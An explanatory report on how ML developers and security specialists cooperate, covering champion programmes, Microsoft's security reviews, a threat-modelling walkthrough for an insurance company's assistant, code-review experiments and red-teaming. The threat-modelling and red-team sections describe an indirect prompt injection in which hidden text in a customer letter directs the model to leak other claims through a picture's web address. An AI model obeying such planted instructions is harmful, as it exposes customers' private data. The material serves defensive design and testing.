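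Embedding specialists in teams would cost more, since the company would need 25 of them instead of four, and it might not find that many. Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 experts from 12 companies for *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* and found that a shortage of skilled staff made every other problem worse. An embedded specialist may also start to share the team's deadline and object less often.

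A team with a security champion still makes its own security decisions. The champion advises colleagues and takes hard questions to the specialists. If 25 champions each spend half a day a week in the role, the company loses the work of 2.5 full-time developers. Champions already know the product, which Black Duck, a security vendor, considers their main advantage over outside staff. But they usually know much less about security, and ML teams may have few good candidates. Gallatin noted that many ML developers come from doctoral research and have little experience of building software at scale.

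A security champion programme can fail because everyone else decides that security is now the champion's job. On a team of eight, for example, the champion then has half a day a week to check everyone's work and no authority to delay anything, while the other seven pay less attention than before. AppSec Santa warns that programmes that make champions scapegoats for vulnerabilities collapse within months. A company can reduce the risk by making the author of each change responsible for its security and asking the champion only for advice. OWASP's *Security Champions Guide* recommends building the role into quality processes that staff already follow and showing champions concretely what they will gain.

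Most large companies could reasonably combine these arrangements. Champions can answer routine questions in every team, and the few teams with the most valuable or exposed models can have their own specialist. A central person or group still has to make the decisions that affect everyone, such as who may read the training data.

### Eight months inside one team

*An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021) describes how security knowledge spread through one development team at an American software company. One of the researchers, a doctoral student with a background in security, worked there as a software engineer three days a week for eight months. The team had five other engineers and made two security-related products. Management had recently told the team to take security more seriously.

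Management asked an engineer who knew a lot about security to improve the team's practices alongside normal work. This role was close to that of a security champion, although most champions start with less knowledge. For three months, the engineer's efforts had no visible effect on how the team worked. The engineer and one colleague went through checklists from two security standards on their own, and the rest of the team heard about this only in brief morning updates. The engineer complained that "nothing is being done about it".

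Progress began when the engineer showed everyone a threat model of one product and suggested the whole team score the known weaknesses together. Everyone read the descriptions beforehand and gave each weakness a risk score. When scores differed, people had to explain theirs, and the team scored again until it agreed. One engineer tried to end a disagreement by adopting the others' number, but the lead engineer demanded a reason for the change.

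The security expert also learned from the discussions. Someone had found a private key on a server that anyone on the internet could reach, and the lead engineer helped work out why. The company had once used that server to install the product at customers' sites, and staff still used it to set up tests. The tests did not need a public server, so the team moved the installation script to an internal one.

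Other engineers then began to check inputs without being told to, and one urged a neighbouring team to update a framework. But the team still struggled to fit security work into its schedule. After adding a few security items to one plan, the lead engineer suggested including "some real tickets" as well. The team logged 15 security problems outside the checklists, approved work on eight and scheduled six, but customers' requests then displaced two of those six.

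Tuladhar and colleagues conclude that the engineers learned because they applied the knowledge to their own product. This is plausible, since the expert had reported some of the problems before and nobody had been interested. But the expert now had demonstration attacks, which the researcher helped to build, and the researcher found one of the first flaws. These influences are hard to separate with one team and no comparison group. The count of 15 vulnerabilities is more than most research in this area offers, but it mainly reflects how hard people looked. Nobody measured whether the team's new code contained fewer flaws.

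Other studies address that question less directly. For *We make it a big deal in the company*, Haney, Theofanos and colleagues (2018) interviewed 21 highly experienced people at organisations that build cryptography into their products. They found strong security cultures, careful choice of cryptographic tools and rigorous testing. Security can evidently become routine where the product depends on it, although the interviewees were describing their own organisations. In *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion*, Jaatun and Cruzes (2021) used a case study of champions to suggest steps for setting up and maintaining the role. Cruzes adds in *Do you even Champion?* that some champions are much more effective than others, partly because of how leaders work with them.

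AppSec Santa reports that organisations with active champion programmes scored 25% higher overall in BSIMM14, a 2023 survey of companies' security practices. This is probably weak evidence that champions make software more secure, because the score measures security activities rather than vulnerabilities, and a company that invests in champions probably invests in other activities too.

### A common vocabulary

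Champions and specialists can't help each other much if they mean different things by a word such as "backdoor". Public catalogues of attacks can prevent some of this confusion.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary computer attacks, so the layout is familiar to many security specialists. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and gives each technique a code. It also includes case studies.

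The entry for prompt injection, for example, has the code AML.T0051. It separates direct injection, which the attacker types into the model, from indirect injection. If a CV scorer gives top marks to an unqualified applicant, an ML developer can use this entry to recognise a known attack instead of dismissing the score as an odd error. A security specialist can record the incident under the code, look for similar cases, and use the rest of the catalogue to consider what the attacker might try next.

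OWASP's lists are closer to advice for developers. Each entry in its list for LLM applications explains a risk, gives examples and suggests defences. One entry, Excessive Agency, covers models that have more tools, wider permissions or more independence than their job requires. The developer and the specialist could use this entry as a checklist when they cut back the CV scorer's permissions. OWASP has a separate list for ML in general, which includes poisoned training data.

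Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, notes that using the frameworks from MITRE and NIST takes initiative and a high level of training, which ML teams often lack. A security champion could pick out the few framework entries that apply to the team's system.

Teams also need a record of how each particular model is protected. Many developers publish a model card, a short document in a format from 2019 that covers the model's intended use, training data and test results. None of its nine sections is about security. Appel proposes a tenth, with five fields:

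- **Risk analysis:** how sensitive the data is, who will have access to the model, and what an attacker could gain.
- **Training and evaluation data:** where the data came from and whether anyone cleaned it to remove poisoned examples.
- **Model security:** which defences the developers applied to the model itself.
- **Stealing and inference attack mitigations:** how many queries a user may send in a given time, whether anyone analyses users' behaviour, and whether ordinary protections such as logins are in place.
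- **Security testing:** what tests the model has been through, and the results.

For the CV scorer, the field on stealing and inference might read: "Each account may submit five CVs a day. The service returns a score from 1 to 10. Nobody reviews usage." An ML developer who wants to reuse the model on another website learns that the model needs a limit there too. A specialist notices that the limit applies to each account, so someone with 100 accounts could submit 500 CVs a day without anyone noticing. Together they can assess the danger better than either could alone, because the specialist can judge how easy it is to open 100 accounts and the developer can judge whether 500 scores a day are enough to copy the model.

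Appel recognises several problems with the proposal. A published card might help attackers, particularly if the model is public, although a company could keep the detailed version internal. Whoever fills in the card may not know the answers, and many developers don't complete the existing sections. Appel cites a study in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards covered risks and limitations. The proposal is also untested. Appel suggests making the section compulsory for some of an organisation's staff, then attacking systems with and without it and comparing how often the attacks succeed.

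### Security in Microsoft's performance reviews

Developers may know how to make their work secure but have no incentive to do it. Microsoft tried to give its developers an incentive. In 2023 a Chinese hacking group broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including senior American officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated and in April 2024 called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate".

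Microsoft had by then launched its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. In May 2024 it promised to base part of senior executives' pay on security progress and to put a deputy chief information security officer in each product group, a form of embedding at management level. A staff memo that August, published by GeekWire, made security a "core priority" for every employee. Each employee had to set a security priority, which they could adapt to their job, and discuss their progress with their manager in regular reviews. The reviews influence bonuses, but Microsoft did not specify how much the new priority could affect pay.

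Microsoft loosened the rule after a little over a year. In November 2025 it dropped the question about how an employee's actions had made the company more secure, according to a Verge article reposted by digitpatrox as *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*. Employees now set goals, at least one of which must be about security. *Microsoft updates policy, removes DEI from required employee assessment areas*, from People Matters, describes security as the only required priority left.

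The results come mostly from Microsoft itself. *Securing our future* (2025) reports that engineers' sentiment about security had risen by nine points since early 2024 and that the company detected and fixed 99.5% of working secrets in code. Microsoft measured the sentiment baseline in February 2024, six months before the reviews changed, so other parts of the programme may explain the rise. The 99.5% figure may also exclude secrets that Microsoft's scanners missed, since it is hard to see how any company could count those.

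Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources and repaired more than 550,000 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as reached, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress.

These repairs are substantial, but they are weak evidence that the reviews changed anyone's habits. In late 2025 Microsoft had the equivalent of 35,000 engineers working full-time on security, and they could have achieved a lot even if nobody's bonus depended on it. The number of repaired flaws also doesn't show how many new ones developers are adding. Outsiders have been fairly positive. In TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*, security entrepreneur Katie Moussouris said the first report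 looked promising. When *Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, 2026) examined the overhaul that September, the reports of results again came from company leaders.

The Verge's article also contains a less flattering account. In 2025, while the original rule was in force, Microsoft added a coding model from Elon Musk's company xAI to GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. One anonymous employee said the model was released with "a rushed security review" and an unwilling engineering team. If this single complaint is accurate, Microsoft put the launch ahead of security even though everyone involved had a security priority in their performance review.

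### Reviewing and sharing incidents

Tying pay to security may also discourage people from admitting mistakes. An ML developer who finds their own key in a public notebook should report it immediately. If the report could cost them a bonus, they may instead quietly delete the key and hope nobody has copied it.

In a blame-free review, the people involved in an incident explain what they did and why it seemed reasonable, and the company promises not to punish honest mistakes. The group then looks for the conditions that let the mistake do damage. In the case of Microsoft's storage link, a search for someone to blame would have ended with the researcher who created it and missed the design of the links and the scanner's mistake, which retraining the researcher would not have fixed.

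The main objection to blame-free reviews is that people may stop feeling responsible. Assigning repairs to "the team" may achieve as little as Equifax's patching email did. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted all of Microsoft's senior leaders held accountable for the changes it recommended. A company can avoid blame and keep accountability if it forgives the developer who reports a leaked key and holds a named manager to a date for the repairs. The case for blame-free reviews rests mainly on this reasoning and on experience in other fields, such as aviation. Little direct evidence shows whether they reduce security incidents in ML teams.

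Other companies could learn from the same reviews but rarely see them. Participants in the 2022 workshop that Musser and colleagues describe wanted regular exchanges about attacks on AI systems, but had no trusted forum for them. The AI Incident Database relies on public reports and mostly covers failures and misuse rather than deliberate attacks. Musser and colleagues expect that, without better sharing, most companies will notice the problem only long after attackers have exploited it. In 2024, MITRE opened a channel through which organisations can exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents.

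Companies have legal reasons not to discuss their security failures. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection regulator, has brought many cases against businesses that failed to protect customers' data. Musser and colleagues think it could also accuse a company of deception for advertising a model as robust when it has foreseeable weaknesses. American courts have decided so few cybersecurity cases on their merits that a company can't be sure what the law requires. A frank account of a failure might help a regulator or customer build a case, so a cautious lawyer will probably advise against circulating one.

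The commercial reasons for not sharing incidents are at least as strong. A company that shares an incident risks embarrassment and worried customers, while its competitors get most of the benefit. Disclosing a weakness in a model is also riskier than disclosing an ordinary software flaw, because the company may have no complete fix and attackers could use the description straight away. Many participants in the workshop stressed that transparency should not include telling the public about every vulnerability.

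Sharing also works only if recipients recognise the problem in their own code. After Meta fixed its unsafe message handling, more than six months passed before the developers of other inference servers dealt with nearly identical code. A useful report would name exactly what ML developers should search for, such as the function that unpickles messages. It could leave out the company's name, its customers and the size of the loss, which are the details lawyers worry about most.

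## How do developers and specialists review an ML design together?

Threat modelling takes place while a system is still being designed, when a team can remove many weaknesses by changing the design diagram, before they cause an incident. It depends heavily on ML developers and security specialists pooling what they know, as the invented example below illustrates.

An insurance company downloads an open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone can download) and plans to fine-tune it on 200,000 letters about customers' claims to teach it the company's products and vocabulary. All 2,000 employees will then be able to use it as an assistant that searches internal files.

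### Drawing the system

Five people meet for two hours. The ML developer will fine-tune the model, and a software developer will connect it to a chat page and the files. The security specialist will look for ways to attack the plan. A claims manager knows where the letters come from and who may read them, and the product manager can approve time and money.

The reviewer should be qualified and should have had no part in designing the software, according to the NIST publication *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). If a specialist embedded in the ML team helped choose the design, someone else has to review it.

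The group starts with a data-flow diagram, in which boxes stand for people, programs and stores of data, and arrows show what moves between them:

1. The ML developer downloads the model from a public website to a training machine.
2. The training machine reads letters from the claims archive, which only 40 employees may open, and produces the adapted model.
3. An employee types a question into the chat page, which passes it to the model.
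4. The model sends a request to a search tool, which looks through the company's shared drive and returns passages from the files.
5. The model writes an answer, and the employee's browser displays it.
6. Customers email letters and attachments, which claims staff save on the shared drive.

The developers would probably leave out the sixth arrow because they think of the drive as holding the company's own files, but the claims manager knows that strangers wrote many of them.

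Next, the group marks the trust boundaries, which are the places where data or requests pass between parts of the system that different people control or that have different permissions. In this design, every arrow crosses one. That includes the arrow for the answer shown in the browser, because a browser can contact outside websites while it displays a page.

### Looking for threats at each boundary

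STRIDE, a checklist that began at Microsoft, takes its name from the initials of six kinds of threat:

- **Spoofing:** an attacker pretends to be another person or program.
- **Tampering:** an attacker changes data or code without permission.
- **Repudiation:** someone does something and can later deny it, because there is no reliable record.
- **Information disclosure:** someone sees data they have no right to see.
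- **Denial of service:** an attacker makes the system unavailable or too slow to use.
- **Elevation of privilege:** someone gains rights that nobody gave them.

In *Experimental Approaches*, a chapter of a threat-modelling textbook, Shostack (2014) describes several other techniques as building blocks that a team can add to data-flow diagrams and STRIDE. The insurance group considers all six STRIDE threats at each of its six boundaries, which makes 36 combinations, most of which take a few seconds to dismiss.

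The model download is a familiar danger because a malicious file could run code on the training machine (elevation of privilege). *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in 2023 by the British and American cybersecurity agencies (NCSC and CISA) with partners in 16 other countries, recommends treating such files as untrusted third-party code.

The ML developer would spot that training on the letters creates a risk of information disclosure. Language models can repeat passages from their training documents, so an employee might get the assistant to produce a customer's diagnosis. The security specialist could easily miss this, because access to the archive is properly restricted to 40 people and the model looks like a file of numbers. But the archive's permissions don't carry over to the model, which has no record of who may read which sentence. Booth and colleagues recommend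 keeping track of models trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to restrict them to people who already have access to that data. Restricting the assistant this way would cut its users from 2,000 to 40.

The search tool has the opposite problem. It runs under its own account, which can open every file on the drive, so an employee who asks what a colleague earns may get an answer from a file that the employee can't open (elevation of privilege, leading to information disclosure). A specialist would look for this early, because programs with broader permissions than their users are a common flaw in ordinary software. The ML developer would probably miss it, because access to more files improves the tool's test results, and developers don't usually test with questions whose answers the user isn't allowed to see.

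The specialist can also spot repudiation more easily. If an employee uses the assistant to read a neighbour's claim, the drive's records show only that the assistant's account opened the file. The ML developer may keep employees' questions to improve the model but remove their names for privacy. The specialist would want the names kept, which would make the log sensitive too, and NCSC and CISA advise protecting logs accordingly.

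The ML developer better understands the risk of denial of service. A security specialist would limit how many questions each employee can send per minute, as for any website. The developer knows that computation also grows with the length of the text, so a single question with a 300-page document attached can occupy the processors for as long as hundreds of short ones. The assistant therefore also needs a limit on text length.

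No member of the group would be likely to work out the most serious attack alone. A customer sends a letter containing hidden text, and the claims staff save it on the drive. Weeks later an employee asks about similar claims, and the search tool passes the letter to the model. The hidden text contains instructions for the model to end its answer with a picture from a certain web address and to write the details of the other claims into that address. When the employee's browser tries to fetch the picture, it sends the address, including those details, to the attacker's server.

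The claims manager knows that strangers' letters reach the drive. The ML developer knows that the model can't reliably tell an instruction from a document, and the specialist knows that fetching a picture sends information out. The attack depends on all three facts. It also fits several STRIDE categories. The group shouldn't argue over which one is correct, because the categories are only meant to remind people of possible threats.

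Real people don't fit these roles this neatly, and many ML developers would notice the search tool's permissions. STRIDE also can't supply knowledge that nobody in the review has. If the ML developer had never heard of models repeating their training text, the group would probably have discussed the archive's lock under "information disclosure". MITRE's ATLAS catalogue can fill some of these gaps.

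### Ranking the threats

The group can't fix everything before launch, so it estimates how much each threat would cost in an average year and compares that with the price of a fix. It assumes that each fix removes its threat completely and that the company will replace the assistant after a year. The numbers below are invented.

| | Search tool opens restricted files | Model repeats customers' letters |
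|---|---|---|
| Probability in a year | 30% | 2% |
| Cost if it happens | €200,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Average yearly loss | €60,000 | €40,000 |
| Price of a fix | €50,000 | €50,000 |

On these figures, the company would fix the search tool first because that saves €10,000 on average. It would leave the letters unchanged because removing personal details from them costs €10,000 more than it saves.

But the 2% is a guess. If the true probability is 4%, the average loss from repeated letters is €80,000. That threat then moves to the top of the list, and fixing it saves €30,000. The order changes at 3%, and the fix starts to pay for itself at 2.5%. Ten years without an incident would be only weak evidence for 2% over 4%, because a company would have about an 82% chance of getting through them if the yearly probability were 2%, and about a 66% chance if it were 4%.

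The group should therefore write down a range, such as 0.5% to 8%, and check whether the decision would be the same at both ends. Here it would differ, so better information is worth getting. The ML developer could fine-tune a trial copy of the model, give it the first half of each of 1,000 letters and count how often it completes them with real personal details. If it never does, the true rate for prompts of this kind is probably below 0.3%. The yearly probability also depends on how many people try and how cleverly they choose their prompts. The specialist is better placed to judge that, so both of them need to contribute to the estimate.

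Some fixes take so little work that the group can skip the calculation. For example, a software developer might need only an afternoon to stop the chat page from loading outside pictures.

### Decisions and owners

The meeting ends with a decision on each threat, and one named person responsible for it:

| Threat | Decision | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious model file | Open it on an isolated machine first | Marta, ML developer |
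| Model repeats letters | Run the 1,000-letter test before using the full archive | Marta, ML developer |
| Search tool opens restricted files | Search with each employee's own permissions | Piet, software developer |
| Hidden text sends data out | Block outside pictures and links in answers | Piet, software developer |
| Nobody can tell who read a file | Log the employee's name, and restrict the log | Yusuf, security specialist |
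| Long documents block the service | Limit the length of questions | Marta, ML developer |
| Hidden text makes an answer wrong | Accept for six months, then review | Ingrid, product manager |

The last threat has no complete fix, and the company may reasonably accept it. The product manager is responsible for that decision because weighing the assistant's usefulness against its risk is a business matter. The group records the manager's name and a review date beside the risk so that nobody can later claim it was forgotten.

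Going through the decisions may also lead the group to a better design. The search tool can already find letters for employees who have permission to open them. If the company trained the model only on product manuals and left the letters to the search tool, the model could not repeat letters from its training data, and the drive would check permissions on every request. This change is easy to make while the group is still discussing the design, but the company would have to retrain the model if it had already trained it on the letters.

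### What official guidance asks for

In their supplement to the SSDF, NIST's general framework for secure software, Booth and colleagues give high priority to assessing a design's risks through threat modelling or a similar method. The AI threats to assess include poisoned training data, malicious inputs and outputs, prompts that overload the system, attacks through suppliers, disclosure of information, stolen weights and badly configured data pipelines. They also suggest checking that no model makes important security decisions without a human involved. Under the SSDF itself, organisations should also record risks and design decisions.

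Booth and colleagues describe their recommendations as a starting point rather than a checklist. The recommendations don't cover the deployment and operation of AI systems, so the insurance company would need other guidance on monitoring the assistant once employees are using it.

NCSC and CISA take a broader view of harm and want organisations to consider what would happen to users and society, as well as the system, if an AI component behaved unexpectedly or an attacker took control of it. An organisation should first make sure that AI is the right tool, and remember that sensitive data makes a system a more attractive target. It should also document its decisions and restrict what the AI can do, for example when it changes files or sends output to other systems. Data scientists and developers should know the threats well enough to help risk owners make decisions.

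This guidance supports most of what the insurance group did. It does not cover who should attend such a meeting or how to rank the threats, and these choices largely determine whether ML developers and security specialists learn anything from each other.

NIST is revising the underlying framework. In December 2025 it released a draft, *SSDF Version 1.2*, with new examples for the risk-modelling task. NIST planned to finish it by the end of March 2026, but in mid-April the project's home page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 and the AI supplement as the final texts. ETSI's more recent European standard builds on the 2023 guidelines, according to techUK.

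### Threat modelling in New York

*The Battle for New York* (2018), by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, tested a threat modelling method in a working organisation. Earlier research had mostly compared methods in classrooms, with students or fictional scenarios. The organisation was New York City Cyber Command, which defends the networks of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. Between June and November 2017, 25 of Cyber Command's 67 staff completed the study. Most were technicians, such as security engineers and network administrators. The participants had on average almost 15 years of experience in IT and security, but none had applied a threat modelling method at work.

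The researchers taught Center of Gravity, a method from military strategy, instead of STRIDE. Participants identified the one asset their work most depended on, listed what it needed to function, asked what could disrupt those things and who could exploit that, and wrote a defence plan. Each attended a one-hour class, then spent up to an hour applying the method to their own job. The analysis took less than 37 minutes on average.

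The 25 plans contained 147 measures. Participants judged that 33% were new, 31% would improve existing defences and 36% were already in place. Two senior leaders of the organisation thought that 24 of the plans would deal with the threats they described, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out. One of the vaguer plans included "Better change control" without specifying what to change.

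After 30 days, 21 participants said they had put at least one of their measures into practice, and 20 were using ideas from the method in their daily work. Of the other five, four were too busy and one wanted more training.

After 120 days, the researchers checked the organisation's records for three of the new defences. Staff had installed monitoring software on 1,331 previously unmonitored machines, and it detected 541 intrusion attempts. They had required a second proof of identity for 80 accounts, which stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges. They had also invited outside researchers to attack a public website for 24 hours, who found three unknown vulnerabilities that staff then fixed.

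This is better evidence than most research on security culture offers, because it comes from system records as well as people's opinions. Still, it is hard to tell how much threat modelling contributed to the outcomes. Stevens and colleagues had no control group, and the participants were volunteers. The city also reorganised its cybersecurity staff into Cyber Command halfway through the study, which could have brought new attention and a willingness to change. The monitoring software would have detected the same intrusion attempts whatever the reason for installing it.

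Stevens and colleagues reply that many of the measures were standard, but that the organisation had not adopted them despite years of following official standards. This is a fair point for threat modelling, although any exercise that gave experienced staff two hours to think about their defences might have worked equally well.

The study also can't show that developers and specialists do better together. Its participants were security and IT staff, nobody was designing an ML system, and each person wrote a plan alone. Stevens and colleagues suggest that working in pairs would have made the vague plans more specific, but they didn't test this. Tuladhar and colleagues observed a case closer to the insurance example, an American software team whose members worked together to score their product's weaknesses.

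A direct test would be to plant ten flaws in an ML design and count how many a mixed group of developers and specialists finds. The right comparison would be the combined lists of developers and specialists working separately, because swapping lists takes less effort than holding a meeting. The separate lists might well include the repeated letters and the search tool's permissions. They would probably miss the hidden text that sends data out through a picture, because no single person had all the facts.

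### Time, unused lists and changing designs

Many ML teams would object that they don't have the time. The insurance company's meeting takes ten hours of work in total, which is reasonable for a product that 2,000 people will use but too much for an experiment that a developer will abandon within days. A sensible rule would be to hold the meeting only when a design is about to get real users, sensitive data or the ability to act on other systems.

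AI may also reduce the work. In July 2026 CIS and SAFECode (2026), two non-profit organisations, added AI-enabled threat modelling to their guide to secure software. A language model could probably produce a decent first list of threats from a diagram, but it would miss that customers' letters end up on the shared drive if the diagram didn't show it.

Another common complaint is that threat modelling produces long lists that nobody acts on. New York's vague plans show how this can happen. Within a week of finishing their sessions, six participants there turned a wall of the main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, which staff worked through in two-week periods. This seems to have helped, and managers later made the board official. Tuladhar's team had no such protection for its scheduled repairs, and customers' requests displaced some of them. Assigning each item an owner is therefore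 not enough if the owner's manager fills the same two weeks with other work.

ML designs also change quickly, so an early threat model may soon be out of date. The usual response is to keep updating it. Help Net Security's *How Secure by Design helps developers build secure software* (2026) reports that the guide from CIS and SAFECode treats a threat model as something to maintain as the software and its use change. Booth and colleagues suggest periodic updates for later versions of a model. Waiting until the design settles would be worse, because the model may already have been trained on the letters by then.

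Updating is also much quicker than starting again, because the group only has to look at what is new. Suppose that after six months the insurance company lets the assistant send emails to customers. The group adds one arrow to the diagram. Hidden text in a letter could previously cause a wrong answer at worst, but now it could make the assistant email a stranger's claim file to the letter's author. The product manager accepted the risk from hidden text when the assistant couldn't send anything, so she has to decide again before the feature goes live.

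## How well do code reviews and red teams find flaws?

Threat modelling can catch weaknesses in a design, but developers may add others when they write the code. Organisations can use code reviews and red teams to look for these. In a code review, a colleague reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the product. A red team attacks its own organisation's system with permission. Many software teams already review changes for quality, so applying security knowledge during reviews takes little extra effort. The experiments on code review used ordinary software, though, so their results apply to ML code only by analogy.

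### What reviewers notice

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review by hand a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including SQL injection. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a manager can't pick the best reviewer by counting reports.

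In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested whether reviewers miss flaws because they don't recognise them or because they aren't looking for them. They asked 146 people, most of them working software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The instructions did not mention security. The researchers randomly gave 80 people a version with a textbook SQL injection flaw and the other 66 a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so that a user could gain something by entering a negative one. Both versions failed to validate input properly, but 52 of the 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection and only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked number.

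The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection, another 7 found the unchecked number, and 60 never found their flaw. A warning seems to help mainly with flaws that people already know. Some of the gain may have come from the second look itself, since nobody looked again without a warning.

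A second experiment, reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), divided 150 people into four groups and had them review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log and used MD5, the outdated hash function that some of the Bonn freelancers also chose. One group got no special instruction. The other three were told to look for security problems, and two of these also got a checklist.

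| Instruction | Found the logged password | Found the outdated hash |
|---|---|---|
| None (33 people) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist matched to the code (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws, the three instructed groups made 54% of the possible detections and the uninstructed group made 12%. The detection rate was therefore about four and a half times as high with instructions, which is still a large effect for a sentence or two of text.

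The checklists made no significant difference, even though the shorter one was tailored to the code, with only seven items that all applied. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. For the outdated hash, the results are consistent with the longer checklist doing anything from cutting the odds of detection to a third to tripling them. But more than half of the people with the tailored checklist still overlooked the logged password, so a checklist doesn't guarantee that reviewers will notice a problem.

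The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. Others said they had been checking the code's structure or had assumed someone else would assess its security. Similarly, many developers in the password experiments left out protection that nobody had asked for.

Reviewers may not realise how rarely they think about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, most of whom worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what they focus on in a review, only nine mentioned security. When then asked about security, 111 said they always consider it.

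Security defects also rarely came up in real reviews, making up fewer than 1% of 430,000 review comments from open-source projects, according to *SecureReviewer* (2025). *SeRe* (2026) cites a similar figure, about 1%, for Google's Chromium browser project. These percentages don't show how many flaws reviewers missed, because most changes may have had no security flaw to comment on. *SeRe* also reports that reviewers often flagged problems such as programs failing to release memory, but often missed SQL injection. An ML team could probably improve its reviews by naming a few dangers in the review request, such as unpickling outside files or printing keys in a notebook. The experiments didn't test whether reviewers would still pay attention after seeing the same request many times.

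### When a second reviewer helps

If reviewers find flaws independently, adding reviewers raises the chance that at least one of them finds a given flaw. Suppose each has a 30% chance of finding it. Two reviewers both miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so at least one finds it 51% of the time. With three reviewers, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

Real reviewers aren't independent, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. In an illustration with invented numbers, half of a system's flaws are model weaknesses and half are ordinary software flaws. An ML developer finds 50% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and a security specialist does the reverse, so each finds 30% overall.

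| Reviewers | Model weaknesses found | Software flaws found | All flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ML developer | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| One security specialist | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Two ML developers | 75% | 19% | 47% |
| One of each | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The two ML developers together catch fewer software flaws than the 51% expected of independent reviewers because they usually miss the same ones. The mixed pair catches more than 51% because each reviewer tends to catch what the other overlooks. The chance that two people both miss a flaw is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance, which measures whether they miss the same flaws more or less often than independent reviewers would. The product is 0.49 for both pairs. The covariance is +0.04 for the two developers and −0.04 for the mixed pair, so the developers together miss 53% of flaws and the mixed pair misses 45%.

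A mixed pair of one ML developer and one security specialist finds more flaws than two ML developers only if the specialist is good enough. If the specialist found only 30% of the software flaws and no model weaknesses, the mixed pair would find about 44% of all flaws, fewer than two ML developers would. A specialist who knows nothing about the system may therefore be a worse second reviewer than another developer.

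*SeRe* cites a finding from 3,126 open-source projects that those with thorough code reviews had fewer vulnerabilities, but that the number of reviewers made little difference. Shared blind spots may help explain why adding reviewers helped so little. Careful projects probably do many other things well, so the finding doesn't prove that reviews prevented the flaws. Nobody seems to have tested mixed pairs of reviewers on ML code, though the experiment would be fairly cheap to run.

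Telling reviewers to look for security flaws takes even less effort. If reviewers without that instruction each independently found 12% of flaws, a team would need about six of them to match one instructed reviewer in the 2022 experiment.

### How a joint red-team exercise works

Code reviewers can't tell from the code whether a fine-tuned model will obey a hidden instruction, and they may not notice that two harmless-looking parts are dangerous together. A red team can test for both by attacking the running system. The insurance company from the threat-modelling example could do this before launching its assistant, using a security specialist and an ML developer who had no part in the design.

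The testers first agree on rules of engagement with the product team. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) explains that such rules set the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate, the limits and the legal protection for testers who act in good faith. In this exercise, the attacker is a customer who can only send letters and wants to get another customer's claim details out of the company. The testers work on a copy of the system filled with invented customers. The rules also name who can stop the exercise and who will receive the findings.

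Piet, the software developer, was supposed to stop the chat page from loading outside pictures, because loading them could send data to an attacker. When the attack begins, the specialist finds that the page blocks pictures in new answers but still loads them when an employee reopens an old conversation. The ML developer writes hidden instructions in several styles and tries each one 50 times, since a language model may respond differently to the same text. The best version works three times, a 6% success rate. If the attempts are independent, a customer who sends 50 such letters has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.94⁵⁰).

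The testers' report includes the exact letter, the settings, the success rate and the leaked data, so that Piet can repeat the attack. It lists the flaw in the chat page, which he can fix, separately from the model's tendency to follow hidden instructions, which nobody can fully fix. For weaknesses like the second, Sinha and colleagues recommend recording a general class of vulnerability, listing each working attack under it, and adding layers of protection around the model.

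Finally, Piet repairs the chat page, and the testers repeat their attack with some variations. They also check that the assistant still answers ordinary questions. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red-teaming is only a performance unless teams rank the findings, fix them and verify the fixes. The multinational software team in the German study, for example, fixed few of the flaws found in its penetration test before the workshop.

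### Microsoft's tests of 100 AI products

Microsoft has one of the longest records of this kind of work, having formed its AI red team in 2018 to cover both security and harmful behaviour by the models themselves. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that the team had run 80 operations since 2021, and that apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (AI assistants) 15%. About three-quarters of the products were therefore systems built around a model.

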